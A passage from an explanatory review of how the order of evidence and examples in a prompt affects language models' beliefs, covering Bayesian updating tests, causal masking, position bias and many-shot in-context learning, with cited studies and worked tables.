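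A language model that reads several documents and answers once is roughly like a person who judges after seeing all the evidence, while one that gives a new estimate after every message is more like a person who revises step by step. The analogy is loose because the model still has all the earlier text in its context when it answers.

### Forgetting is different from overreacting

Recency can also arise without any contrast effect, if old evidence simply fades. A simple way to describe this is to change Bayes' rule slightly:

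new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b × weight of the new item

Let a be the weight a reasoner gives its earlier belief and b the weight it gives new evidence, both 1 for a perfect Bayesian. Starting from even odds, two items with weights e₁ and e₂ give a final log-odds of b × (a × e₁ + e₂), so the first item counts a times as much as the second, whatever b is. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* makes this point about people guessing the contents of a hidden box from a series of coloured beads. Someone who underweights their earlier belief (a below 1) should show recency, while someone who only misjudges the strength of new evidence (b above or below 1) should reach the same final belief in any order.

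*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) describes language models with a similar discount. At a discount of 0.9 per step, an observation ten steps back would count for about 35% of its original weight. The tests used sequences of 100 observations, such as rolls of a biased die whose favoured face switched halfway through. Some discounting of older observations is sensible there, because the rolls before the switch no longer describe the die, but it is an error when the evidence is exchangeable.

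Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, use a version of this idea that also covers primacy. Their memory parameter is zero for someone who weighs all the evidence equally, positive for someone who forgets early evidence, and negative for someone "stubborn" who gives later evidence less and less weight. They fitted it to the choices of people and language models in a game with four buttons, one of which shows red 90% of the time and the others half the time. The player tries buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the biased one.

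Extended reasoning mainly helped the models use the evidence they had collected, and did less to help them choose which button to try. On average, it cut the losses from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points and those from poor sampling by 3.0 points. Given the evidence GPT-5 had seen after 15 rounds, the button it named had an average Bayesian probability of 52% of being the biased one without extended reasoning, and 80% with it. Some of this gain may have come from better treatment of early evidence, since reasoning also moved the models' fitted parameters closer to those of people.

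A model's prior belief is, in a sense, its earliest evidence, and models sometimes discard it. In *AutoDiscovery* (2025), GPT-4o's belief in the claim "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" started at 0.96 and fell to 0.51 after it was given 25 facts for the claim and 25 against. If the facts had been balanced in strength, they would have cancelled out and left the belief near 0.96. The paper's method, which combines the prior with the evidence, gave 0.74. Both figures are well above 0.51, though this is only one claim and an old model.

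### Moving one result through a prompt

In October 2026, Igoe and colleagues isolated the effect of position with a test based on EDB-Bio, their collection of biology forecasting problems. Each problem had a hypothesis, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a particular cancer cell line, and ten short experimental results, one that strongly supported the hypothesis and nine that were neutral. They put the supporting result in position 1, 4, 7 or 10, kept the neutral ones in the same order, and asked for the probability that the hypothesis was true. They used 256 problems from each of three areas of biology.

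The table shows the average stated belief when the supporting result came first, minus the average when it came in one of the three later positions. Positive numbers mean primacy, with the result carrying more weight when it came first. Ibis0 is the team's name for the versions of the open model Qwen3-30B that they trained on these problems. The classifier version outputs a number directly instead of writing it as text.

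| Model | Reasons in text first? | Bias towards position 1 (dB) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 (classifier) | No | +1.01 | +0.82 to +1.22 |
| Qwen3 | No | +0.69 | +0.21 to +1.18 |
| Qwen3 | Yes | +0.20 | +0.11 to +0.30 |
| Ibis0 | No | +0.18 | +0.10 to +0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Yes | −0.03 | −0.29 to +0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0 | Yes | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

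The largest bias, the classifier's 1.01 dB, multiplies the odds by about 1.26, enough to move a belief from 90% to 92%. Claude Opus 5 had a small bias in the other direction, enough to move a belief from 50% to about 48%, and GPT-5.6-sol had no detectable bias. These effects are small, but several could add up if someone arranged many pieces of evidence. An average across hundreds of problems can also hide larger shifts in individual ones.

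Whether a test finds an order effect also depends on which positions it compares. In the version of Ibis0 that answers without reasoning, the supporting result had about as much influence in last place as in first, so a test of only those two positions would have found no order effect.

The belief-adjustment model can't explain these findings, because a neutral item should leave the belief unchanged and there is no conflicting evidence to create a contrast. The position of the result must have affected how much weight the language model gave it.

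Reasoning before answering moved the bias away from the first position by 0.49 dB in Qwen3 and 0.45 dB in Ibis0, although the interval for Qwen3 barely excludes zero. Igoe and colleagues accurately describe this as a reduction in primacy, but it doesn't always improve consistency. In Ibis0, reasoning turned a primacy effect of 0.18 dB into a slightly larger recency effect of 0.27 dB.

The same study found that the models overreact to evidence. The team grouped each model's belief changes by size and measured how much the true odds of the hypothesis differed between groups. If a model's updates are the right size on average, a 10 dB change in its belief should match a 10 dB change in the true odds, giving a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means its updates are too large.

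Every model had a slope below 1, from 0.13 for Qwen3 without reasoning to 0.89 for Ibis0 without reasoning, the only one whose interval included 1. A slope of 0.13 means that a result that moved Qwen3 from 50% to 91% should, on average, have moved it only to about 57%. The classifier, which made the most accurate forecasts overall, had a slope of 0.41. The formula above shows that overreaction alone would not make order matter, so correcting the size of a model's updates would not necessarily remove its position bias.

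The team also tested whether models combine conflicting results consistently, by giving each model a supporting result, a matching result with the opposite effect, and then both together. If a model treats the two as independent evidence, their separate weights should add up to the weight of the pair. The average discrepancy was 7.54 dB for Qwen3 without reasoning, 2.87 dB for Qwen3 with reasoning, 1.55 dB for Claude Opus 5, and 0.26 dB for GPT-5.6-sol. The researchers averaged over both orders of the pair, so these discrepancies are separate from any order effect, and most are much larger than the position biases. Some discrepancy may be reasonable, since two directly opposed results might make a careful reader doubt both.

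### The martingale property

Researchers can also look for errors in belief updating without knowing the right answer. A Bayesian's current belief should equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold after seeing the next piece of evidence. This is the martingale property:

current belief = expected value of the next belief

In the warehouse alarm example, the belief in a burglar is 80% after the guard reports a forced door. The camera would show nobody 40% of the time if there was a burglar and 80% of the time if there wasn't. The footage therefore has a 48% chance of being empty, which would lower the belief to 67%, and a 52% chance of showing someone, which would raise it to 92%. The weighted average, 0.48 × 67% + 0.52 × 92%, is 80%, the same as the current belief. If the average were higher, the investigator could expect their belief to rise and should have raised it already.

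*Martingale Score* (2025) measures this by comparing changes in models' beliefs with their starting beliefs. For a Bayesian, the two should be uncorrelated. If high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, the model is favouring what it already believed, which the paper calls belief entrenchment. A negative correlation suggests that the model gives up its starting beliefs too easily, but random error in measuring those beliefs can also produce one.

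*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used this test on models that repeatedly proposed batches of biochemical candidates and saw the results. It also compared how far beliefs moved to how much uncertainty the evidence removed, which are equal on average for a Bayesian. The results ruled out entrenchment. Beliefs moved most after the first batch and were better calibrated afterward, which suggests that the models overwrote most of their prior knowledge in one step.

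In their 2024 paper *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck and colleagues tested whether language models satisfy the martingale property. They found violations in controlled experiments with coin-flip data and normally distributed numbers, as *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts. A violation rules out exact Bayesian prediction on exchangeable data, but it doesn't show whether early or late evidence has more influence. Satisfying the property is weak evidence of good reasoning, because a model that ignores all evidence and never changes its belief also satisfies it. A predictor can even satisfy the property while its predictions depend on order, so researchers still need to shuffle the evidence to test for order effects.

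Falck and colleagues could observe the models' beliefs only through sampled outputs, which makes it hard to tell a drifting belief from a side effect of sampling. *From Drift to Coherence* instead tracks the probability a model gives each possible answer as the model reads its own earlier outputs.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models fail these tests but argue that the failures may cost little. They score predictions by log loss, which is larger the less probability a model gave to what actually happened, and measure how much a model loses compared with an ideal Bayesian. For exchangeable data, the loss splits into two parts:

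average loss from using one order = loss of the prediction averaged over orders + extra loss from not averaging

The second part is the loss caused by order sensitivity. Suppose the correct probability of heads is 50%, and a model predicts 60% after seeing the earlier flips in one order and 40% after seeing them in another. Each prediction adds about 0.029 bits of loss on average, compared with predicting 50%. The average of the two predictions is 50%, so all of the added loss comes from order.

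After 256 observations of two-outcome data, the total loss was 0.020 bits per prediction for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter version. These are good predictions by log loss, but 0.020 bits would still be compatible with one order giving 58% and another 42%, which could matter a great deal to someone making a single decision near a 50% threshold. The result also concerns long runs of simple symbols, and models may handle a few conflicting arguments quite differently.

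### The same answer can have different weight behind it

Two models can give the same probability now and respond very differently to the next piece of evidence. Suppose we start with no idea how biased a coin is. Our best estimate of the chance of heads is 50% after one head in two flips, and also after twenty heads in forty. Another head raises the first estimate to 60% but the second only to about 51%. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the current prediction a belief's content, and defines the belief's weight as the number of new observations it is worth.

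To measure this weight, they gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, a belief about a coin and then a set of new flips. They calculated how strongly the updated answer depended on the proportion of heads in the old information and in the new flips:

weight = number of new flips × (dependence on old information / dependence on new flips)

If the updated answer depends twice as strongly on the old information as on 16 new flips, the old information counts as much as 32 flips. An ideal reasoner would count 64 old flips as 64, whether the prompt lists them one by one or gives only the totals.

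The language models treated 64 coin flips as 20 to 53 flips when they were listed and as 9 to 151 when they were summarised, and larger models were no closer to 64. These errors change the relative weight of old and new evidence. If 16 new flips follow the original 64, they should make up 20% of the combined evidence. If a model treats the 64 old flips as only 20, the new ones make up 44%, which would look like a recency effect. If it treats the old flips as 151, the new ones make up about 10%, and the early evidence dominates.

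The wording of the question also changed the weight. In one case, a stated probability of heads carried as much weight as 54 observations under one wording, while under another no new evidence changed the estimate, although both questions had the same Bayesian answer. When the models first wrote out the counts in their reasoning, 64 flips counted as 58 to 67 under either wording. The answer followed the written count even when the count was wrong, so this method is only as reliable as the model's counting.

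Two orderings of the same evidence might lead a model to the same probability but affect how readily it revises that probability when the next message arrives. A shuffle test that compares only final answers could miss this difference.

### Why the direction varies

Experiments in which a model gives one answer from two conflicting documents often find primacy, meaning that the first document carries more weight. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), six fairly small open models answered biomedical questions from a correct document and an incorrect one. All six were more accurate when the correct document came first, although the gap for Qwen3.5-9B was only 2.1 percentage points and could be due to chance. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models were more likely to keep their initial belief when the document confirming it came first. For Llama-3.1-70B, the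 probability was 3.5% higher. Fitch found primacy in all ten conditions of the Gemma test.

These results fit Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction of primacy when people judge only at the end. Evidence that arrives one piece at a time can have the opposite effect. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) revealed points on an unknown curve one by one and asked models to predict the rest. When one point contradicted the others, the models recovered least if it came late, because fewer supporting points followed it. The models' confidence fell and then rose as points arrived, and it reached its minimum earlier when the most informative points came first. The language models could reach different final states when the same points came in a different order, while a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves, always reached the same one.

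The timing of the judgment can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 5 answered only once in the EDB-Bio test but slightly favoured later evidence, and the models that read an image with a conflicting description also answered once but favoured the attachment placed last. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the effect of order varied considerably with the model and the kind of conflict. Putting the correct evidence first noticeably helped Qwen3-8B and Open-Mistral-7B, but not every model. Models built for reasoning were generally less affected by order, and OpenAI's o3-mini was the most stable of those tested.

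## Why does position influence what a model concludes?

Most language models process text in one direction, so they can use the first of two documents in a prompt when processing the second, but not the reverse. Position encodings, training and the model's own written reasoning can strengthen or weaken the resulting order effect.

### Attention and the causal mask

A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, which at first encodes little more than which word the token is. The model updates these lists in a series of layers, often several dozen, then uses the last token's list to predict the next token.

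Attention is the step in each layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, the model scores how relevant every available token is, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the information those tokens hold.

Models learn by predicting the next token in existing text. This would be trivial if they could use that token, so the causal mask gives every token after the current one an attention weight of zero.

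Suppose a prompt contains three items from the warehouse case, and treat each as a single token:

1. The guard's report of a forced door comes first, so its representation can draw only on itself.
2. The empty camera footage can also draw on the forced door, so its representation can include the conflict between the two.
3. The question of whether a burglar set off the alarm can draw on all three items, and the model computes its answer at this position.

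If we swap the order of the evidence, the model represents the footage on its own and the door in light of the footage. The answer still draws on both items, but their representations have changed. This makes order effects possible but doesn't determine their direction. After reading about a forced door, the model might give empty footage more weight because it is surprising, or less because the model explains it away.

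### What happens when researchers change what each token can draw on

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested whether the causal mask changes answers. They gave four-option reading questions to 21 open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. When the passage comes last, the mask keeps the models from using it as they process the options, and the models did little better than with no passage at all.

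Five worked examples with the passage last raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the lower accuracy. Failure to recall the options does not explain it either, since the models could repeat 94.7% of them exactly, slightly more than when the passage came first.

The researchers then intervened inside the models. When the passage came first, blocking the options from drawing on it lowered accuracy by 26.8 points. When the passage came last, replacing the options' internal representations with those from the better order raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2. Blocking probably caused some extra damage, because it left accuracy at 42.5%, well below that of the passage-last order it was meant to imitate. The two improvements are better evidence that the mask causes much of the gap,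 though neither closed it.

Models that can draw on text in both directions had much smaller gaps. The gap was 2.3 points for Flan-T5, whose encoder reads the whole prompt in both directions before a decoder writes the answer. It was close to zero for Dream, which fills in text by gradual refinement instead of writing strictly from left to right.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) reports similar evidence from seven commercial models. Each model received the whole prompt twice, so every token in the second copy could draw on the full text of the first. Repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the improvement came from the repeated content.

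Both experiments mainly concern the order of a question, its options and the material needed to answer it. The same constraint applies to two pieces of evidence, but its effect there could be much larger or smaller.

### Why early tokens gain influence

The mask also gives early tokens more routes to the answer. In the three-item example, the forced door can affect the final position directly, or indirectly through the footage. Adding layers creates more indirect routes.

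Suppose there are three items, and each position spreads its attention equally over every item available to it. After one layer, each item makes up a third of the final position, but the first item also makes up half of the second position and all of the first. In the next layer, the final position averages all three positions, so the first item's share of it rises to (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 61%.

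Real transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's result to the token's existing representation instead of replacing it. The right-hand column of this table shows the results if each layer keeps half of the old representation.

| Layers | Shares of first, second and third items, attention only | Shares with residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 17%, 17%, 67% |
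| 2 | 61%, 28%, 11% | 32%, 24%, 44% |
| 3 | 79%, 18%, 4% | 45%, 25%, 30% |

With attention alone, the first item increasingly dominates. Residual connections preserve more of the last item, so after two or three layers the middle item has the least influence. But the first item keeps gaining, and after four layers in the example the last item has the least influence, at 20%, compared with 56% for the first and 24% for the middle. If each layer kept more of the old representation, the last item would hold its advantage over the middle item for longer.

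Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of the attention-only result. Under mild limits on the size of the model's weights, the share of the token at position j after t layers satisfies

share ≤ C × (1 − (j − 1) × ε)^t, for every j above 1

where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The bound shrinks with every layer, and shrinks faster for later tokens, so in a deep enough network the first token would end up with all the influence, whatever the text says. Trained models don't behave this way, and Wu and colleagues acknowledged the mismatch as an open problem.

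Adding residual connections to the attention-only theory largely corrects its predictions. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured how much each layer of a trained model relies on attention and how much on the representation it already has. They used these measurements to predict how strongly each position influences the next token. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the predicted influence was misplaced by an average of 9% of the text's length, compared with 62% for the attention-only theory.

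A good match like this is only a correlation, but the team also changed attention strength inside six models. The influence of early and late positions shifted in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

The U-shape can appear before a model has learned anything. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) gave a 24-layer Qwen2 network random weights and measured how strongly a small change at each of 2,048 positions would affect the final output. The beginning and the end already had the most influence. In the mathematical version of this result, however, only the last token has the advantage at the end. That token is usually part of the question or instructions, so residual connections alone don't explain why the last document would have extra influence.

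*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the pattern of positional influence in trained models also stays stable when the words are scrambled. The paper examined short texts, so the pattern isn't just an effect of long contexts.

### Position encodings that favour nearby tokens

Attention by itself has little information about how far apart two tokens are, so most transformers add a position encoding. ALiBi, one common method, lowers the attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens. RoPE, which is more widely used today, rotates the tokens' representations by an angle that depends on position. Both can give nearby tokens more weight.

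This pulls against the advantage that early tokens gain with depth. For a penalty of m per token, Wu and colleagues derived the distance at which an earlier token has the most influence, again without residual connections:

most influential distance = number of layers / (e^m − 1)

With 20 layers and a penalty of 0.5, the most influential token is about 31 places back. Doubling the penalty brings it to about 12, and doubling the number of layers instead moves it to about 62.

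The researchers tested the idea by training small networks on lists of eight labelled items. Two positions in each test list contained the same item with different labels, and the researchers swapped which position had the correct label. Deeper networks favoured the earlier position more strongly. Both position encodings weakened this preference, the distance penalty more than RoPE. Because the researchers set the depth and encoding themselves, the results are causal evidence, but only for networks far smaller and simpler than a commercial model.

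Chowdhury found that removing RoPE from the untrained network made almost no difference. This is compatible with the other results, because RoPE's rotations have no systematic effect on random representations but can favour nearby tokens once training has given the representations some structure.

### The "lost in the middle" effect

The U-shape first became well known as a problem with finding information. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports that GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the document containing the answer was in the middle of the prompt. Researchers call this "lost in the middle".

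Li and colleagues repeated the test on newer models in four languages. They placed the right document at one of five positions among 20 and asked 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

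Most of the models still had a U-shape, but a gap of two or three points between the best and worst of five positions could be largely chance. The other 19 documents were picked at random from the same dataset, which makes them easier to rule out than the near misses a search engine usually returns. These results therefore probably understate the problem for real searches, but the large effect reported earlier is clearly not typical of newer models on simple lookups.

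### What training rewards

A model's training may also teach it to favour certain positions. In October 2025, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, tested this by training networks from scratch on lists of 64 random words. They trained GPT-2 and Llama networks, which are decoder-only transformers with a causal mask, on three tasks:

- When the task was to repeat the whole list in any order, the networks recalled nearly everything but tended to start from the beginning.
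- When it was to repeat only the last few words, they recalled the later words better.
- When they trained on both tasks together, the GPT-2 networks developed a U-shape. Llama's recall stayed almost perfect, though it now started from either end of the list.

Since the researchers chose the tasks, this shows that what a network has to retrieve can cause recency and a U-shape, but not that the mix of tasks in ordinary training data causes them in commercial models.

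The preference for the beginning, called primacy, is harder to explain this way, because every word matters equally when the task is to repeat the whole list. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other architectures on that task. A recurrent network, which updates a memory as it reads one word at a time, also showed strong primacy. T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, recalled words equally well from all positions and was about equally likely to start its recall anywhere in the list. This supports the idea that one-directional processing causes primacy, although T5 differs from the other networks in other ways too.

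Wu and colleagues found a similar role for training data. Their small networks developed a U-shape in accuracy when the training answers were always at the first or last position, but not when the answers were spread evenly. Chowdhury found a U-shape before training, but in how strongly each position can affect the output rather than in accuracy. The two findings are compatible because a network can learn to retrieve information reliably from a position that starts with little influence.

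### Attention sinks

Trained transformers often direct a large share of their attention to the first token, even when it carries almost no meaning. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. One possible explanation, from the theory of Wu and colleagues, is that the first token is the only one that every other token can attend to.

To test whether sinks cause primacy, Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the attention layers where the sinks were strongest. When the networks had to recall the whole list, accuracy fell for all of it but most for the first word, and primacy disappeared. The same disruption had no significant effect when the networks had to recall only the last few words.

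The intervention disrupted whole layers, so the loss of primacy may have been part of more general damage to long-range recall. A control experiment makes the result somewhat more convincing, because disrupting attention to other positions harmed recall only near those positions.

### Models without attention

If attention were the only cause of position bias, models without it should treat all positions alike. Mamba is a good test because it has no attention. It keeps a memory of fixed size, divided into many channels, and updates each channel after every token:

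new memory = a × old memory + b × new input

The model adjusts a and b as it reads. A channel that keeps 90% of its memory at each step retains about 0.5% of an input after 50 tokens, while one that keeps 99% retains about 61%.

Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, gave a 7-billion-parameter Mamba model lists of facts such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked it to complete one of them. It did best with facts near the beginning and end of the list. This U-shaped pattern was stronger when every fact used the same verb.

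Stopping a small group of channels with unusually long memory from carrying forward the first fact made the model much worse at recalling it, while disabling the same number of random channels had little effect. This is fairly direct evidence that these channels cause primacy in the model. The explanation for recency is that newer inputs have had less time to fade. As expected, adding random tokens before the question reduced recall of the latest facts, but it reduced recall at other positions too.

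Like most transformers, Mamba can't revise how it processed earlier text. In Ok and Lee's test of passages and answer options, a Mamba model had a gap of 18.5 points between the two orders, even larger than the transformers' gap. One-directional processing therefore seems to matter more than attention itself.

Whether a model is a transformer doesn't determine which end of the text it favours. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) inserted the same token at several places in a long run of random tokens, then tested which of the tokens following it each model would predict next. They averaged over thousands of random sequences so that the meaning of particular words couldn't explain the results. Mistral, a transformer, favoured later occurrences, a Mamba model favoured earlier ones, and Gemma's preference shifted as the number of repetitions grew. No pattern separated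 the four transformers from the three other models.

### Building on earlier reasoning

Written reasoning can overcome some of the mask's limits because it comes after the whole prompt, so each new token can draw on all the evidence. When Ok and Lee asked their models to think step by step, the gap between the two orders fell from 14.7 points to 7.5. In Gemini 3 Flash, it fell from 11.8 to 2.0.

In the 20-document test, Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning. Without it, the model failed to reconcile conflicting documents on 38% of them and missed the most relevant document on 28%. So reasoning seems to help models compare evidence as well as find it.

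But reasoning also has an order of its own, because the model adds each step to its context before writing the next. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) splits the process into two parts:

P(reasoning and answer | question) = P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question and reasoning)

A prior belief can shape both a model's reasoning and the answer it draws from that reasoning. Each reasoning step also depends on all the steps before it. If a model starts by writing that the forced door points to a burglar, it may then suggest that the burglar avoided the camera. If it starts with the empty camera footage, it may suggest that the door was already damaged. Both pieces of evidence remain available throughout, but the first interpretation has become part of the text that the model continues.

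*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) tested the influence of early steps by slightly altering a correct conclusion to make it wrong, then inserting it as the model's first reasoning step. The model continued from the word "Alternatively", which should have encouraged it to reconsider. Accuracy was still much lower than when the inserted step was correct. However, the inserted step was a complete conclusion, which probably has more influence than a tentative reading of one document.

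It is less clear that early steps matter more than later ones. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), 33.5% of early errors carried through to the final answer, compared with 27.4% of errors in the middle of the reasoning and 22.5% of late ones. But early errors also have more steps left in which to spread. Among cases with three or four steps remaining, the rates for early, middle and late errors were 29.4%, 23.1% and 30.6%, so the steady decline disappeared. Task difficulty mattered more than the error's position.

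Models can also change their preferred action while reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), agents did so six times on average before settling, typically around the middle of the reasoning. They settled about a third of the way through in the shortest quarter of reasoning texts and 60% of the way through in the longest quarter. An early interpretation may therefore be more likely to decide the outcome when reasoning is brief.

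Other evidence that models stick to their first impression is correlational. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* reports that models' beliefs before and after reasoning were highly correlated, and suggests that reasoning often rationalises the initial belief. But the beliefs would also be correlated if the initial belief was well supported. *DERELAB* (2026) found that when new information contradicted earlier conclusions, models showed a significant bias towards those conclusions in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type, though the effect was negligibly small in at least one.

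None of these experiments shows the whole chain from document order to first interpretation to final belief. A direct test would reverse the documents, replace only the first reasoning step with the one the model produced under the original order, and check whether the original answer returned.

### From recall to belief

Most of the causal evidence concerns recall or finding a correct answer, which isn't the same as giving evidence the right weight. Herasimchyk and colleagues came closer to measuring belief by measuring how much each token affects the output, but they did so for the prediction of ordinary text. They leave even the connection to "lost in the middle" accuracy for future work.

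Igoe and colleagues offer a more direct comparison because their biology forecasts measured changes in belief. For their Ibis0 model without reasoning, a supporting result had less influence on average in the two middle positions than at either end, which resembles the U-shape found in recall. But the effect was small, and its direction differed in other models in the same test. The recall experiments identify plausible causes of order effects on belief, but their results aren't enough to predict the size or direction of those effects in a particular model.

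## What does a long run of examples do to a model?

A prompt can contain worked examples as well as evidence. A model can pick up a pattern from a series of examples and apply it to a new case without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The number of examples has a large and fairly regular effect on the model's behaviour, while their order usually has a smaller effect that is harder to predict.

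### How examples teach a pattern

Suppose a prompt lists twelve sentences, with the label "bar" after each complaint and "foo" after each pleasant remark. A model can then label a new complaint "bar", although nothing in its training linked that word to complaints. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three small open models do this. The work falls to attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer:

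1. At each label, some heads store the type of sentence that came just before it.
2. At the new sentence, other heads compare its type with the stored types.
3. These heads copy the labels that match, which raises the probability of the right answer.

More examples usually improve a model's accuracy, but they can also reduce it. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 128 examples that included written-out reasoning. Going from 16 examples to 128 raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry problems from 66% to 73%. Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't reason at length before answering, sometimes did worse on mathematics with more examples.

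### Why the change can look sudden

When all the examples show the same behaviour, each one can count as evidence that the model should behave that way too. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe the build-up with a formula that we can write as

log-odds after N examples = starting log-odds + g × N^h

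The starting log-odds measure how likely the behaviour is without any examples, and g is the weight of the first example. The exponent h is between 0 and 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

Suppose the behaviour starts at −24 dB, or 0.4%, with g = 4 dB and h = 0.5.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −24 dB | 0.4% |
| 4 | −16 dB | 2.5% |
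| 16 | −8 dB | 14% |
| 36 | 0 dB | 50% |
| 64 | +8 dB | 86% |
| 100 | +16 dB | 98% |

The probability rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, even though the examples do not become more persuasive. The 36th example adds a twelfth as much weight as the first but moves the probability about three times as far, because a given weight has the most effect when the probability is near 50%. A test with only a few examples could therefore miss a large change that would appear with more.

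Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of a certain personality, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities in conditions they had held back. It also predicted where the behaviour would become more likely than not:

number of examples needed = (−starting log-odds / g)^(1/h)

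In the table, this is (24 / 4)², or 36 examples. The researchers also altered the model's activations to push it towards or away from each personality. In the formula, this changes only the starting log-odds. Starting at −12 dB instead of −24 dB would cut the number of examples needed to 9. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, began to adopt the personalities after a few examples.

A good fit to this curve doesn't prove that the models follow Bayes' rule. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derived a stricter Bayesian law in which every example has the same weight. In small models trained on artificial data, this law predicted the later part of the learning curve better than competing formulas, but several non-Bayesian formulas described the whole curve about as well.

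### Does the order of the examples still matter?

Bigelow and colleagues' formula includes the number of examples but not their order. They used 100 random sequences for each number of examples, so any effect of order would have largely averaged out.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, gave models such as GPT-3 the same handful of examples in different orders. Changing only the order could move accuracy from nearly the best then known to the level of random guessing. This happened in models of all sizes, and an order that worked well for one model did not carry over to another.

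More recent tests have found much smaller effects. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-5-nano with 8 to 28 examples per prompt. For each task, they made ten sets of examples and put each set in ten orders. Accuracy had an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 points across sets, so order mattered almost as much as the choice of examples. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of ten orders would typically be about 6 points apart. Some of that spread may be chance variation between runs.

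Larger models were generally less sensitive to order, but GPT-5-nano was more sensitive than most of the open models. Developers can look for a good order by trying several on practice questions. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to get within 2% of the best order's accuracy. But the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another. Training on reordered examples instead aims to make the model less sensitive to order.

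The effects of the number and order of examples can also depend on each other. In *Monte Carlo Sampling for Analyzing In-Context Examples*, Schoch and Ji (2025) found that advice on how many examples to use did not always hold when the examples or their order changed. When they selected examples that worked well in many orders, accuracy was steadier but lower than with randomly chosen examples.

Chung and colleagues examined whether the order of examples still matters in much longer prompts. They confirmed earlier findings that order has little effect on classification once there are many examples. On reasoning tasks, they report that the effect grows with the number of examples. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across five random orders in a repeat test with a new set of examples.

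| Model and task | 16 examples | 32 | 64 | Most tested (90 or 128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, number theory | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, geometry | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, geometry | 3.6 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 6.3 |

Only Qwen2.5-14B shows steady growth, and a standard deviation calculated from five orders could easily be off by a third. These results are good evidence that order still affects reasoning tasks when the run of examples is long, but weak evidence that long runs increase the effect.

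The same team then tried to find better orders. They represented each example as a point, with similar examples close together, and looked for a path through the points without sharp turns. On geometry problems, following such a path raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 75.4% to 80.8% with 64 examples, but by only 0.2 points with 128. Smooth paths also did better than deliberately jagged ones through the same examples in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.7 points. Order can affect even a strong recent model, though a jagged path may be worse than a typical random order.

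Gao and Gao's work suggests how a model can be insensitive to example order on average but sensitive to it in individual prompts. In Qwen3-4B, the heads that copy labels favour late examples, while about two dozen other heads work against whichever label came last. When the researchers disabled this second group, the model was biased toward the most recent label. With both groups active, shuffling twelve examples did not change the model's average preference for the right label, but in half of the prompts it changed the odds between the two labels by a factor of more than 2.7.

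### Examples of unwanted behaviour

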